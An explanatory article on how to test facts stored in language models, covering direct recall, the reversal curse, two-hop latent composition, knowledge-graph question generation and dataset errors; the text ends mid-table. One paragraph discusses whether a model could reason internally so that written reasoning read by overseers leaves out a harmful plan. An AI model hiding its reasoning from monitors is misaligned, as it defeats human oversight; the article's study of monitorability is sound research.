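# Testing direct recall, reverse recall and multi-hop inference in language models

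## What it means to test a fact stored in a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. A model picks up many facts during training, and people consult it much as they would an encyclopedia. One question is not enough to test whether a model has stored a fact, because the model may answer one question about the fact correctly and fail another. For example, it may repeat a fact word for word but fail when the question reverses the fact or when the answer also depends on a second fact. Researchers therefore test direct recall, reverse recall and multi-hop inference separately, often with questions they generate from a knowledge graph, which is a large set of facts in a uniform format.

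### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Most current models work by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

The model computes each term from its weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set, such as a company's documents or a list of questions with their answers.

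Training on the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" adjusts the weights slightly so that "Florence" becomes more probable after "Dante was born in". Neither stage stores the fact at an address where someone could look it up, and nothing in that adjustment requires the model to produce "Dante" from "Florence". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) offer this as a rough explanation of why a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B.

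A fact can also reach the model through the prompt, the text a user supplies with the question. This doesn't change the weights, and the model uses facts in the prompt far more flexibly than facts stored in its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a Gemini model the same descriptions of fictional celebrities through the prompt and through fine-tuning, then asked it to match a description to a name. With all the descriptions in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, it was almost never right, because it favored names that had been answers during training.

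Models show a similar gap when they have to combine facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked three large open models questions that combine two facts, and had them answer without first writing out intermediate steps. The models got every question right when the prompt contained the facts, even with invented names and sixteen decoy chains. When they had to rely on their weights alone, they got 37–64% right, although they had already recalled each fact correctly on its own. A test of stored knowledge must therefore keep the facts out of the prompt, because otherwise it measures how well the model uses facts it is given.

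### Two facts and three questions

The usual way to write down a fact for such a test is as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. Take two triples about people and places that do not exist:

- (Mira Tolland, directs, Harrow Observatory)
- (Harrow Observatory, is in, Velsk)

A knowledge graph is a collection of triples in which the entities are points and the relations are labelled links between them. Many of these tests draw on Wikidata, a public database that is a knowledge graph. Following a single link is called a hop. Every relation has an inverse, which follows the same link in the opposite direction. The inverse of "directs" is "is directed by", and in the training data of *Latent learning* (2025), the inverse of "X contains Y" is "Y subset_of X". A few relations, such as "is a sibling of", are their own inverse.

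Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on two separate documents. One contains the sentence "Mira Tolland directs Harrow Observatory", and the other contains "Harrow Observatory is in Velsk". The names are invented, so neither fact can have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Three questions can then test direct recall, reverse recall and multi-hop inference.

| Tier | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
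| Direct | Which observatory does Mira Tolland direct? | Harrow Observatory |
| Reverse | Who directs Harrow Observatory? | Mira Tolland |
| Multi-hop (here two-hop) | In which town is the observatory that Mira Tolland directs? | Velsk |

The direct question gives the entity that came first in the training sentence and asks for the one that came later, so the model does roughly what training prepared it to do, in slightly different words. The reverse question gives the observatory and asks for the director, so the model must produce the name that always came before the observatory in training.

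Whether a question is direct or reverse depends on the order of the training text. The terms here follow *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which treats the entity the source text mentions first as the subject. If the document had read "The director of Harrow Observatory is Mira Tolland", then "Who directs Harrow Observatory?" would be the direct question. The label is less certain for real facts, because pretraining text often gives a well-known fact in both orders and outsiders can seldom check.

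The two-hop question never mentions Harrow Observatory, which is the bridge entity, or the link between the two facts. The model must identify the observatory and then use it to recall the second fact. If the tester permits written reasoning, the model can treat the problem as two direct questions, writing first that Tolland directs Harrow Observatory and then that the observatory is in Velsk. If the model must reply at once, the same question instead tests whether it can connect the facts internally, which is known as latent composition.

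### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The distinction between the tiers hardly matters in a database, where the two triples are two rows in a table. A direct query specifies the subject of a row and retrieves the object, a reverse query specifies the object of the same row and retrieves the subject, and a two-hop query matches the object of one row with the subject of another. If both rows are present, all three answers follow, so reverse lookup needs no separate test. Berglund and colleagues point out that a traditional knowledge graph has the symmetry that they found missing in language models.

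A language model comes with no such guarantee. It can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other, or recall two facts perfectly on their own and fail to combine them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on symbolic triples until it had learned every single fact, along with many worked two-hop examples. It could then answer new two-hop questions only if the fact needed for the second hop had already served as a second hop in those examples. If that fact had appeared only on its own, two-hop accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued. Their analysis of the model's layers suggests that the lower layers identified the bridge entity, but the upper layers could not start a second retrieval from it, because training on single facts had taught them only to turn a finished answer into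 output. The experiment rules out missing facts as the cause of the failure, though the explanation may not carry over to commercial systems, which are very different from an eight-layer model trained on symbols.

Conversely, a model may answer a two-hop question correctly without being able to supply one of the facts it depends on, if a document in its training text stated the final answer directly. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the facts under test.

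If a test combines a hundred questions from each tier and reports only the share answered correctly, a model that gets 60 right in every tier scores 60%. So does a model that gets 90 direct and 90 reverse questions right but no two-hop questions, and so does one that gets 90 direct and 90 two-hop questions right but no reverse questions. The total would not help someone choose between these three models or work out what to repair in one.

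Even within a single tier, a wrong answer can have more than one cause. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have absorbed the fact that it was Oasis, or it may have absorbed the fact but be unable to recall it from this question. To tell these apart, they first check whether the fact is encoded, meaning that the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it learned it. They show the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and have it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. Success at either task is enough. They count a fact as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, two direct and two reverse, without the passage. In both tests, more than half of the gradable answers to a question must be correct.

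GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models when the study appeared in February 2026, had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without written reasoning, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. Under an ordinary accuracy score, nearly all of those failures would have looked like missing knowledge, and a larger model or more data would have seemed the remedy, even though the facts were already encoded. The label "known" has a drawback too, because a fact doesn't count as known if the model fails in either direction. Calderon and colleagues therefore also report the two directions separately for encoded facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these in response to direct questions and 74% in response to reverse ones.

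### Decisions that depend on the difference

An organisation that trains a model on its own knowledge graph needs to know which kinds of question the model can answer reliably. *GLaM* (Dernbach, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is concerned with graphs such as professional networks and patient records, which a general-purpose model will not have seen. One of its training sentences states that diabetes is treated with insulin and metformin. If a hospital tested its model by asking for treatments of diabetes, it would be testing direct recall. Its staff might well also ask which disease insulin treats, and a perfect score on the first test would give them little reason to believe the answer.

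A similar problem arises when someone corrects a fact. Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights to replace one fact without retraining the whole model. Suppose Harrow Observatory moves from Velsk to another town and an engineer edits the model to match. The direct question about the observatory's location now gets the new answer, but the question about the town of Mira Tolland's observatory may not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of such consequences, including symmetric relations (if Prince gains a sibling, that sibling gains Prince) and two-hop questions that pass through the edited fact. For methods that edit the weights, average accuracy across six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%, even though the test counted only successful edits.

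Later methods have not closed the gap. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three editing methods on a hundred edits from the same benchmark. All three scored zero on the type of question just described, where the edit concerns the bridge entity and the question starts from someone else. Because the scores were identical, the test items may be partly responsible. Two of the three methods scored 100% when the question only used another name for the edited subject, so they would have passed a test made up only of rewordings.

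The third decision concerns oversight. If a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, a person or a second program can read that reasoning and catch a harmful plan. If it can reason internally, the written record may leave out what matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) treats the two-hop question as the smallest case of this problem. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts, and without written steps all four combined separately learned facts no better than chance. This result alone would suggest that models must write out such reasoning, where it can be checked, but models could combine two facts internally when one came from pretraining or when both had appeared in the same document. The paper therefore warns against treating either result as a general limit and suggests testing monitoring directly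 on realistic tasks.

### How the three tests came together

Researchers developed these tests separately. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly. Their collection, LAMA, drew on Wikidata and three other sources. In the sentences made from Wikidata triples, the gap always stood for the object, so these tested single facts in one direction only. Petroni and colleagues argued that the scores were a lower bound, because better-worded sentences might have produced more correct answers. Later work found that the scores could also be too high. According to the survey *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT, the best performer on LAMA, could guess some answers from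 surface cues in the wording, and its accuracy fell sharply when testers added a negation or an irrelevant statement.

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues described how models can fail a question despite answering both of its component questions correctly, and they named this shortfall the compositionality gap. Researchers reported the reversal curse in 2023. Tests of single facts also became more systematic. In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) generated true-or-false, multiple-choice and short-answer questions from four knowledge graphs, but acknowledged that questions built from one triple at a time miss the knowledge contained in combinations of triples.

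In 2024, *GLaM* applied all three tests to a medical graph and a graph of academic publications, under the names fact recall, inverse fact recall and chain-of-reasoning. A year earlier, an editing benchmark by Cohen and colleagues had combined symmetric relations with two-hop questions, but only to check the consequences of an edit.

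## Choosing the facts and generating the questions from a knowledge graph

All three tiers use the same list of triples, so the choice of facts limits what any of the questions can show. The tester must first decide whether the triples will describe the real world, an invented one or a mixture.

### Real, invented or mixed facts

Real facts have the uneven structure that a model will encounter in use. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, prepared 46 million Wikidata triples for training. Of the 10.5 million entities in them, more than 4 million appeared only once or twice, while about 530,000 appeared more than 16 times. A tester who invents a few hundred towns and observatories is unlikely to reproduce this unevenness. With real facts, however, outsiders can rarely tell how often a fact appeared in a model's pretraining data, or whether some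 web page stated a two-hop answer directly.

With invented facts, the tester writes every sentence in which a fact occurs. The tester therefore knows how often the model saw the fact and in which order, and can make sure that no document joins two facts. However, the model learns these facts unusually, from brief fine-tuning on a few uniform sentences. If it fails the test, the training method may be the cause, and the result may not apply to facts it learned from thousands of varied pages.

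Some researchers keep the structure of real facts and change only the names. *SynthWorlds* (2025) pairs documents and tasks about real entities with matching ones about synthetic entities, and the difference between a model's two scores estimates how much its prior knowledge contributes. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that look up facts in a graph as they answer. It replaces every name with a random number, so that "Barack Obama" becomes 39. Scores were substantially higher with the real names, although the facts available for lookup were the same, so the systems had evidently been drawing on what the language model already knew.

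A mixture attaches invented facts to real ones. If the training text contains "Mira Tolland was born in Lisbon", a question about Tolland's country of birth requires the model to combine that new fact with one it learned in pretraining, that Lisbon is in Portugal. Such combinations matter to a company that adds its own facts to a general model. The tester should still report them separately from combinations of two new facts from separate documents, which Balesni and colleagues found harder for models.

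Altered facts can also conflict when items are combined. The editing benchmark *MQuAKE* (2023) alters real facts and then asks multi-hop questions about the consequences. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that 998 of the 3,000 items in a commonly used subset of *MQuAKE* had an answer that an altered fact from another item made wrong. Each item was consistent on its own, but these 998 answers were wrong for a system that received all the alterations together.

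### Why a private or new graph may be familiar

A private graph can contain mostly public facts. A hospital may never have shared its graph, but any large model can already recall that insulin treats diabetes.

New graphs have a similar weakness, because later models may have been trained on the facts in them. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen models questions about films and sports from March 2024, without giving them any documents. Qwen2-72B, with training data up to June 2023, answered 16% of the sports questions. Qwen3-32B, with training data up to mid-2024, answered 33% despite being less than half the size, and on fast-changing sports facts the figure rose from 4% to 27%. Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement cannot explain the rise, since the newer model's rating in a public ranking of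 chatbots was only 6.7% higher. That comparison is weak, because such ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. The older model's near-zero score on fast-changing facts is better evidence that the newer model was trained on the answers.

Choosing material from after the training cutoff helps only partly. Lin and colleagues also generated questions from research papers published after the models' cutoffs. Without seeing the papers, Qwen2.5-72B still correctly answered 18–21% of the single-fact questions. New papers repeat much older knowledge, and some answers are easy to guess.

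The practical remedy is to ask the model every question, in all three tiers, before training it on the graph. He et al. did this with their models to see what the Wikidata training added. For real facts, a wrong answer on this pretest is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, since a model may fail to recall a fact it knows under one wording. Invented names give much better assurance that the facts are new to the model, and the pretest can still catch a name that happens to belong to a real person.

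### Direction belongs to the training text

A triple has a subject and an object because whoever designed the graph wrote the relation one way round. (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, has capital, Paris) are the same fact. Unless someone trains a model on the triples themselves, as He and colleagues did, it never meets this choice. It meets sentences, so the labels "direct" and "reverse" follow the order of those:

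| Training text | "Which observatory does Mira Tolland direct?" | "Who directs Harrow Observatory?" |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Mira Tolland directs Harrow Observatory" | Direct | Reverse |
| Only "The director of Harrow Observatory is Mira Tolland" | Reverse | Direct |
| Both sentences | Direct | Direct |

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) built a question set called WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages with the entities and relations already marked. They kept a triple only if its subject came before its object in the passage. The forward question asks for the object, and the backward question asks for the subject.

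Kitouni and colleagues controlled the order of the facts only in the fine-tuning passages. The open model Mistral 7B answered 21% of the forward questions and about 5% of the backward ones correctly after fine-tuning, but it had already scored about 5% on the backward questions when fine-tuning began. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that its earlier training text contained some of these facts in the opposite order. If so, those few correct backward answers were direct recall from another document. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests that the reversal curse may have been hard to notice at first because models had probably met the most common facts in both orders.

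A tester who controls the training text should log which entity comes first for every triple in every document, and use the log to label questions as direct or reverse. Headings and practice questions can reverse the intended order. A document headed "Harrow Observatory" puts the observatory first even if its opening sentence begins with Tolland. A practice question such as "Who directs Harrow Observatory?", added to teach the model the answer format, also trains the supposedly untrained direction.

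A simpler method is to fix the order of the names in advance, using one sentence pattern per relation and no headings. Preferably, the tester writes half the facts with the director first and the other half with the observatory first. "Who directs …?" is then a reverse question for the first half and a direct question for the second, with the same wording and kind of answer. Otherwise, direct and reverse questions would also differ in the kind of answer they require, and people's names may be harder to produce than the names of observatories.

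Each reverse question must also use the true inverse of the relation. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), exchanging A and B does not always give a valid reverse question. For example, "Tolland admires Reth" does not imply that Reth admires Tolland, so the reverse question has to ask for someone who admires Reth.

### From triples to questions

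Generating questions starts with choosing the relations. Kitouni and colleagues kept only those with at least 500 instances, and He and colleagues removed web addresses, images and coordinates, which few people would ask a model to recall. For multi-hop questions, the relations must also combine sensibly. *MQuAKE* samples chains of two to four triples from Wikidata. Its chains may not loop or use the same relation twice, the subject of "capital" must be a country, and a fact whose object is a country may come only in the last two hops.

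PathQuestion, a 2018 collection based on the now-closed public knowledge graph Freebase, shows why such rules are needed. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) audited it and its companion, PathQuestion-Large, in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*. One question asks for the child of Shah Shuja's parent, and the listed answer is Shah Shuja. In PathQuestion-Large, a third of the records include the entity named in the question among the correct answers, so a model could be marked correct for repeating a name from the question. The wording also merges relations that Freebase keeps separate. For example, "genre" stands for five relations, which cover books, films, albums and two kinds of broadcasting.

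Ambiguous and time-dependent facts should be removed next. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from WebQSP, a widely used question set from 2016. One question is what George Wilson does for a living, but several athletes and a character in *The Great Gatsby* share that name. Another is who is president of Peru "now", and the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Changing facts can also spoil later repairs to a dataset. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026), by the team behind the PathQuestion audit, rebuilt part of MQuAKE using Wikidata queries from early 2025. The original facts dated from mid-2022, so the team did not force them into the new graph. The relation "directs" also changes over time. This does no harm with invented observatories, because the training text describes only one state of affairs, but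 a question about a real director needs a date.

The tester can then write a template for each relation or have a language model write the questions. Luo and colleagues tried both on one of their graphs and got similar scores. The form of the question mattered more. When ChatGPT had to supply a short answer, about 20% of the answers it gave were correct for ordinary questions beginning with a word such as "who" or "where", but at most 5% were correct for sentences with a gap to fill.

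Templates can add meanings that the graph lacks. Some PathQuestion templates render the relation "spouse" as "husband", and one question asks for the sex of Claudius's husband. The annotated path gives the spouse as Aelia Paetina and the answer as "female". Hernandez and colleagues used a chatbot to help find such cases, and they do not treat the number of questions it flagged as an error rate. When they rebuilt MQuAKE, they checked at least three templates by hand for every relation or chain.

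Model-written questions sound more natural but need more checking. In *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026), one model writes each question in the voice of an assigned persona, and mechanical checks reject it if it contains the answer or the name of a hidden entity. A second model then checks that the question states every condition and asks for the right thing. Of the 2,003 small graphs used, 1,498 (about three-quarters) yielded an acceptable question.

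Each entity also needs a list of acceptable names. WebQSP gives "AUD" as the answer to what the Australian dollar is called, so exact matching would reject "Australian dollar". *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports a related fault in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions linked to Wikidata. The expected answer to one question about nationality is "English", and to another it is "France". A model that has learned both facts can still be marked wrong for using the other form.

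The tester can check that an answer is unique by running the question as a database query. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built this check into their own generator, KGQAGen. A model writes the question, its answers and a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs, and the program accepts the question if the query returns the same answers. The check catches many mistakes, but not those that can't be detected from the graph.

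The check that each question has only one answer should run on the largest graph available, before any sampling, because a smaller graph may omit other answers. PathQuestion's published graph, for example, has 3,377 triples, filtered from a source graph of 375,444. When Hernandez and colleagues followed the same relations in the source graph, 5,325 of the 7,105 questions gained further possible answers. Shah Shuja's parent had three more children there, including the emperor Aurangzeb. Some of these additions may not be good answers to the questions as worded, but a uniqueness check on the published graph would have missed them all.

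Finally, the data must be split. In ordinary machine learning, the test items are kept out of training. Here, the training text must include every individual fact, since the model can't recall what it was never taught, but it must leave out the reverse statements and the combinations. Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023), in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*, followed this plan with about 95,000 triples. They trained two models on all the individual facts, then on paths through the graph, excluding the paths behind the test questions. The models learned to reproduce about 96% of the triples in the training format. But even with practice on similar questions, the larger model answered only 44% of the single-fact questions in ordinary English, so a test needs a direct tier even when the model can reproduce the triples.

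Rewordings of a question must also stay on the same side of the split, or the model can train on one wording and be tested on another. Hernandez and colleagues grouped PathQuestion's 7,105 questions into 2,923 families, each with one underlying structure, before splitting them. If the training data includes worked two-hop examples, the tester should note which facts appear in them and in which hop, because these details determined which new questions the small model trained on symbolic triples could answer.

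### Six triples, fourteen questions

Suppose the graph has three directors, three observatories and two towns. Tolland directs Harrow Observatory, Reth directs Senn and Quill directs Pell. Harrow and Senn are in Velsk, and Pell is in Orrin. Each fact appears in its own document, always in the order just given. The generator produces these questions:

| Tier | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which observatory does Tolland direct? | Harrow |
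| Direct | Which observatory does Reth direct? | Senn |
| Direct | Which observatory does Quill direct? | Pell |
| Direct | In which town is Harrow Observatory? | Velsk |
| Direct | In which town is Senn Observatory? | Velsk |
| Direct | In which town is Pell Observatory? | Orrin |
| Reverse | Who directs Harrow Observatory? | Tolland |
| Reverse | Who directs Senn Observatory? | Reth |
| Reverse | Who directs Pell Observatory? | Quill |
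| Reverse | Name every observatory in Orrin. | Pell |
| Reverse | Name every observatory in Velsk. | Harrow and Senn |
| Two-hop | In which town is the observatory that Tolland directs? | Velsk |
| Two-hop | In which town is the observatory that Reth directs? | Velsk |
| Two-hop | In which town is the observatory that Quill directs? | Orrin |

There are six direct questions but only five reverse ones, because two triples share the object Velsk. The clumsy wording "Name every observatory" avoids revealing whether there is one answer or several, as "Which observatory is in Orrin?" and "Which observatories are in Velsk?" would. The table leaves out questions such as "Who directs the observatory in Orrin?", which requires two facts and reverses both. If the model failed that question, the tester could not tell whether it had trouble reversing the facts or combining them.

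The two-hop answers are unbalanced, so a model that always answers "Velsk" gets two out of three right. Zhou and colleagues had this problem on a larger scale. They limited how many questions could share an answer and discarded the excess at random.

Velsk also shows how a one-to-many relation makes reverse questions harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A model that has learned all six facts perfectly in both orders has no reason to prefer Harrow to Senn when asked for one observatory in Velsk. If the generator made the question from the Harrow triple and recorded only "Harrow" as correct, the model's answer will be marked correct half the time. For a town with *k* observatories, the probability is 1/*k*.

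The effect adds up neatly. Suppose every subject has one object, as here, and the generator makes one reverse question from each of *n* triples of a relation, with one accepted answer each. If *m* different objects occur, the *k* questions about any one object contribute *k* × 1/*k* = 1 correct answer between them, so a model with perfect knowledge can expect

reverse accuracy = *m*/*n*

For the location facts this is 2/3. For the birthplaces of 10,000 people from 200 towns it would be 2%, while the same model would score 100% on the direct questions. Someone who knew only those two scores might conclude that the model has a severe reversal curse.

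Accepting any correct answer removes this penalty but makes lucky guesses more likely, since two of the three observatories are correct for Velsk. Asking for the whole list, as in the table, requires the model to recall two facts where the direct question needs one, and Luo and colleagues consider how to score incomplete lists an open problem. Where a subject had several objects, He and colleagues kept one at random. This gives the direct question a single answer, but the reverse question can still have several because many subjects can share that object. The cleanest comparison uses only facts with a single answer in each direction. In the example, these are the three directorships and the location of Pell, which give four direct questions and four matching reverse ones.

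### Composed questions and missing links

The six facts determine the answer to every question in the table. A two-hop question of this kind is a composed question, meaning that it states which relations to follow and the training text contained each fact needed to answer it. "In which town does Tolland live?" is a link prediction question, because it asks for a link that is missing from the graph. Velsk is a sensible guess, but Tolland may commute from Orrin, so a wrong answer would not show that the model had failed to combine facts.

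He and colleagues tested link prediction and composition separately. For link prediction they took 350 facts missing from Wikidata, such as the headquarters location of Tidö Castle in Sweden, and human annotators supplied the answers. For composition they wrote eight rules, each of which derives a third relation from two others, and picked 1,200 cases in which the training data contained both premises but not the conclusion. Training on Wikidata helped somewhat with the missing facts, but the scores did not keep rising as the models memorised more triples, which is unsurprising if the memorised facts did not determine the answers.

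Their compositional items still require more than the question about Tolland's observatory. The query contains only the starting entity and the third relation, so the model must supply the rule as well as both facts. It may fail because it does not know the rule.

Rules that a program finds in a graph bring composition closer still to guessing. Zhou and colleagues used such rules to build BRINK, a benchmark in which the direct answer is missing from the graph but other facts point to it. One of their examples infers Justin Bieber's brother from two facts, that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's father and that Jaxon is Jeremy's child. These make Jaxon a sibling, though it takes a further fact to make him a brother. They accepted a rule if its confidence was at least 0.3, where

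confidence = (cases with both the premises and the conclusion in the graph) / (cases with the premises in the graph)

A rule can therefore qualify even if its conclusion is present in only three cases out of ten. Some of the other seven conclusions may be true facts missing from the graph, but some will be false. In another example, a Nokia phone is inferred to belong to a certain series because its successor does, which is likely but doesn't follow logically. None of the 235 rules from the Wikidata portion has the plain two-step form of a composed question. BRINK is designed to test how well systems that search a graph can make inferences from incomplete records. In a test of whether a model can combine facts stored in its weights, such questions would also measure how well it makes plausible guesses.

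### Graphs, documents and their errors

In *KGQuiz*, Bai, Tan and colleagues (2023) generated 41,000 questions from each of three knowledge graphs: YAGO for encyclopedic facts, ConceptNet for common sense and UMLS for medicine. The five tasks range from judging a statement true or false to writing freely about an entity. To create false statements and wrong options, they replaced the correct entity with a random one, a similar one, one that appears elsewhere with the same relation, or a neighbour of the subject in the graph. Close substitutes make the test harder, but they can also be correct. For example, if Velsk contains both Harrow and Senn, replacing Harrow with its neighbour Senn produces another true statement. The default method avoids this by choosing similar entities only from those with no link to the subject.

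However, KGQuiz does not provide the three tiers. Its single-fact tasks always hide or replace the object, so the direction of each question depends on how the graph stores the fact, not on the order in which the models' training text stated it. Its multi-hop task shows a chain of facts with one wrong entity, which the model must correct. The rest of the chain is visible, whereas a two-hop question hides the bridge entity.

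Unlike a knowledge graph, an ordinary document shows the order in which it mentions entities and contains wording from which a model might have learned the fact. That is why Calderon and colleagues could test encoding with questions that an automated pipeline built from Wikipedia. But a document doesn't come with a list of inverse relations or other valid answers. A program can extract a graph from it, though imperfectly. The extraction method that Lin and colleagues used recovered about 71% of the facts in a test of 106 documents with fifteen checked facts each, so a uniqueness check on such a graph would miss many competing answers.

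Taking facts from a graph and text from another source is riskier than using either alone. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) examines InfoSeek, a set of questions about images that takes its answers from Wikidata but its supporting text from Wikipedia. One answer gives the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial as 10 feet, but the corresponding Wikipedia article doesn't contain that figure. WikiReversal avoids this mismatch because its triples and passages are already aligned. A tester who fine-tunes a model on documents should also confirm that each triple appears in them, which the log of entity order will already show.

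Errors are common even in established sets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues inspected more than 1,000 questions from 16 collections that use knowledge graphs and found that, on average, 57% of the answers were correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 20% for MetaQA, a set about films. They checked only 60 questions from most collections, so an individual figure could be off by about 12 points either way. Automatic generation is not always the cause of errors, since people wrote the WebQSP questions and crowd workers annotated the answers. FreeBaseQA was almost 99% correct, but GPT-4o answered 90% of its questions without the graph, so it would be a poor test of whether training had added anything. A manual inspection of 300 questions from KGQAGen, which includes a query check, found 96% correct.

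Such errors affect the multi-hop tier more, because each question depends on more than one fact. If each fact in a graph is correct with probability 0.96 and errors are independent, both facts behind a two-hop question are correct with probability 0.96² ≈ 0.92. If each fact is correct with probability 0.57, that probability drops to about a third, and a tester could easily mistake the bad data for a model's inability to combine facts.

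*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) gives a checklist for reviewing facts that a model has failed to learn. The reviewer first checks whether the triple is false, vague or the wrong way round, then whether the question has a debatable answer or can be answered without the triple. In doubtful cases, the instructions favour keeping the item as a valid fact that the model did not learn. This caution is sensible because removing bad questions only where the model failed raises its score, while equally bad questions that it happened to get right stay in the test. It is fairer to apply the checklist to a random sample from each tier before the model has answered any questions.

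## Testing direct recall

The direct tier comes first because a model can fail a reverse or two-hop question simply because it never learned the fact. If it cannot recall which observatory Mira Tolland directs, its failure to name Harrow Observatory's director is no evidence of a reversal curse, and its failure to name the town where her observatory is located may have nothing to do with combining facts. Missing facts affect two-hop questions more because each question requires two facts. If a model recalls 70% of the directorships and 70% of the locations, and the gaps are unrelated, it has both facts for only 49% of the two-hop questions. A two-hop score of 45% would then mean that it combined nearly all the pairs it could.

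### Repetition, recall and recognition

"Harrow Observatory" can be the right response to several prompts about Tolland, but it is not equally good evidence after each of them.

| Prompt | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|
| "Mira Tolland directs ___" (the training sentence, cut short) | Repetition of a trained sentence |
| "Which observatory does Tolland run?" | Recall under new wording |
| "Does Tolland run Harrow, Senn or Pell Observatory?" | Recognition among options |

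Misra and colleagues found that a model may repeat its training text well but still recall little from it. After training models on Wikidata, they tested repetition using the training format, with the subject and relation filled in and the object left blank. Their best model scored about 82% on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. To test recall, they gave the models some practice on questions and then asked others of the same kind, such as "Who is the author of Binary?"

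Recognition is easier than recall because the prompt contains the answer, and a multiple-choice score can stay level while recall falls sharply. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialist domain, a model's score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MedMCQA, held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests ask about different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison can't show that the model still recognised the answers it had stopped producing.

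Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, compared recall and recognition on the same words. They gave six open models a definition and asked for the word. In English, the models failed to produce 15–29% of the words in any of 21 attempts. When given four options for the words they had failed to produce, the models recognised about eleven for every one they did not, counting only cases with a clear verdict. However, a model can pass such a test by working out which option fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy that also suited the definition, the models chose the decoy 28–41% of the time, against 25% for blind guessing. They chose the right word, when it was offered instead, 48–61 percentage points more often. Most of the recognition therefore remains after this control, but the raw multiple-choice score alone would overstate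 it.

A hint is a middle ground between a question alone and a list of options. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's answer with the correct first token. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers at least two tokens long, while a random token lowered accuracy. Sok and colleagues note that such a correction does not by itself show that the model had stored the fact, because the token gives information about the answer. In the example graph, the first few letters of "Harrow" rule out both other observatories. Hints and options are useful for examining failures afterwards, but a correct answer given with either should not count as a pass in the direct tier.

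### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues built these distinctions into a benchmark called WikiProfile. They sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini-2.5-Pro select facts that a reader could not easily guess. They then discarded a fact if any question about it was ambiguous or had more than one answer. This left 2,150 facts, each with ten questions.

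One of the facts tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two prompts test whether a model has encoded this fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name. Two direct and two reverse questions omit the passage. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is conversational. The last four prompts are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

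Thirteen models, ranging from the small Gemma3-1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, answered every question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without it. Another model graded the answers, about 4.5 million in total. A model passed a question if more than half of its answers were correct, excluding those that were only partly right or impossible to judge. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either prompt that included the passage, and as known only if it passed all four questions without the passage.

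Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without written reasoning, because a model that can reason at length might work out a fact it had never stored. They test knowledge both with and without it. The combined results give five profiles, shown here for four of the models as percentages of the facts.

| Profile | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, and known without written reasoning ("direct recall") | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
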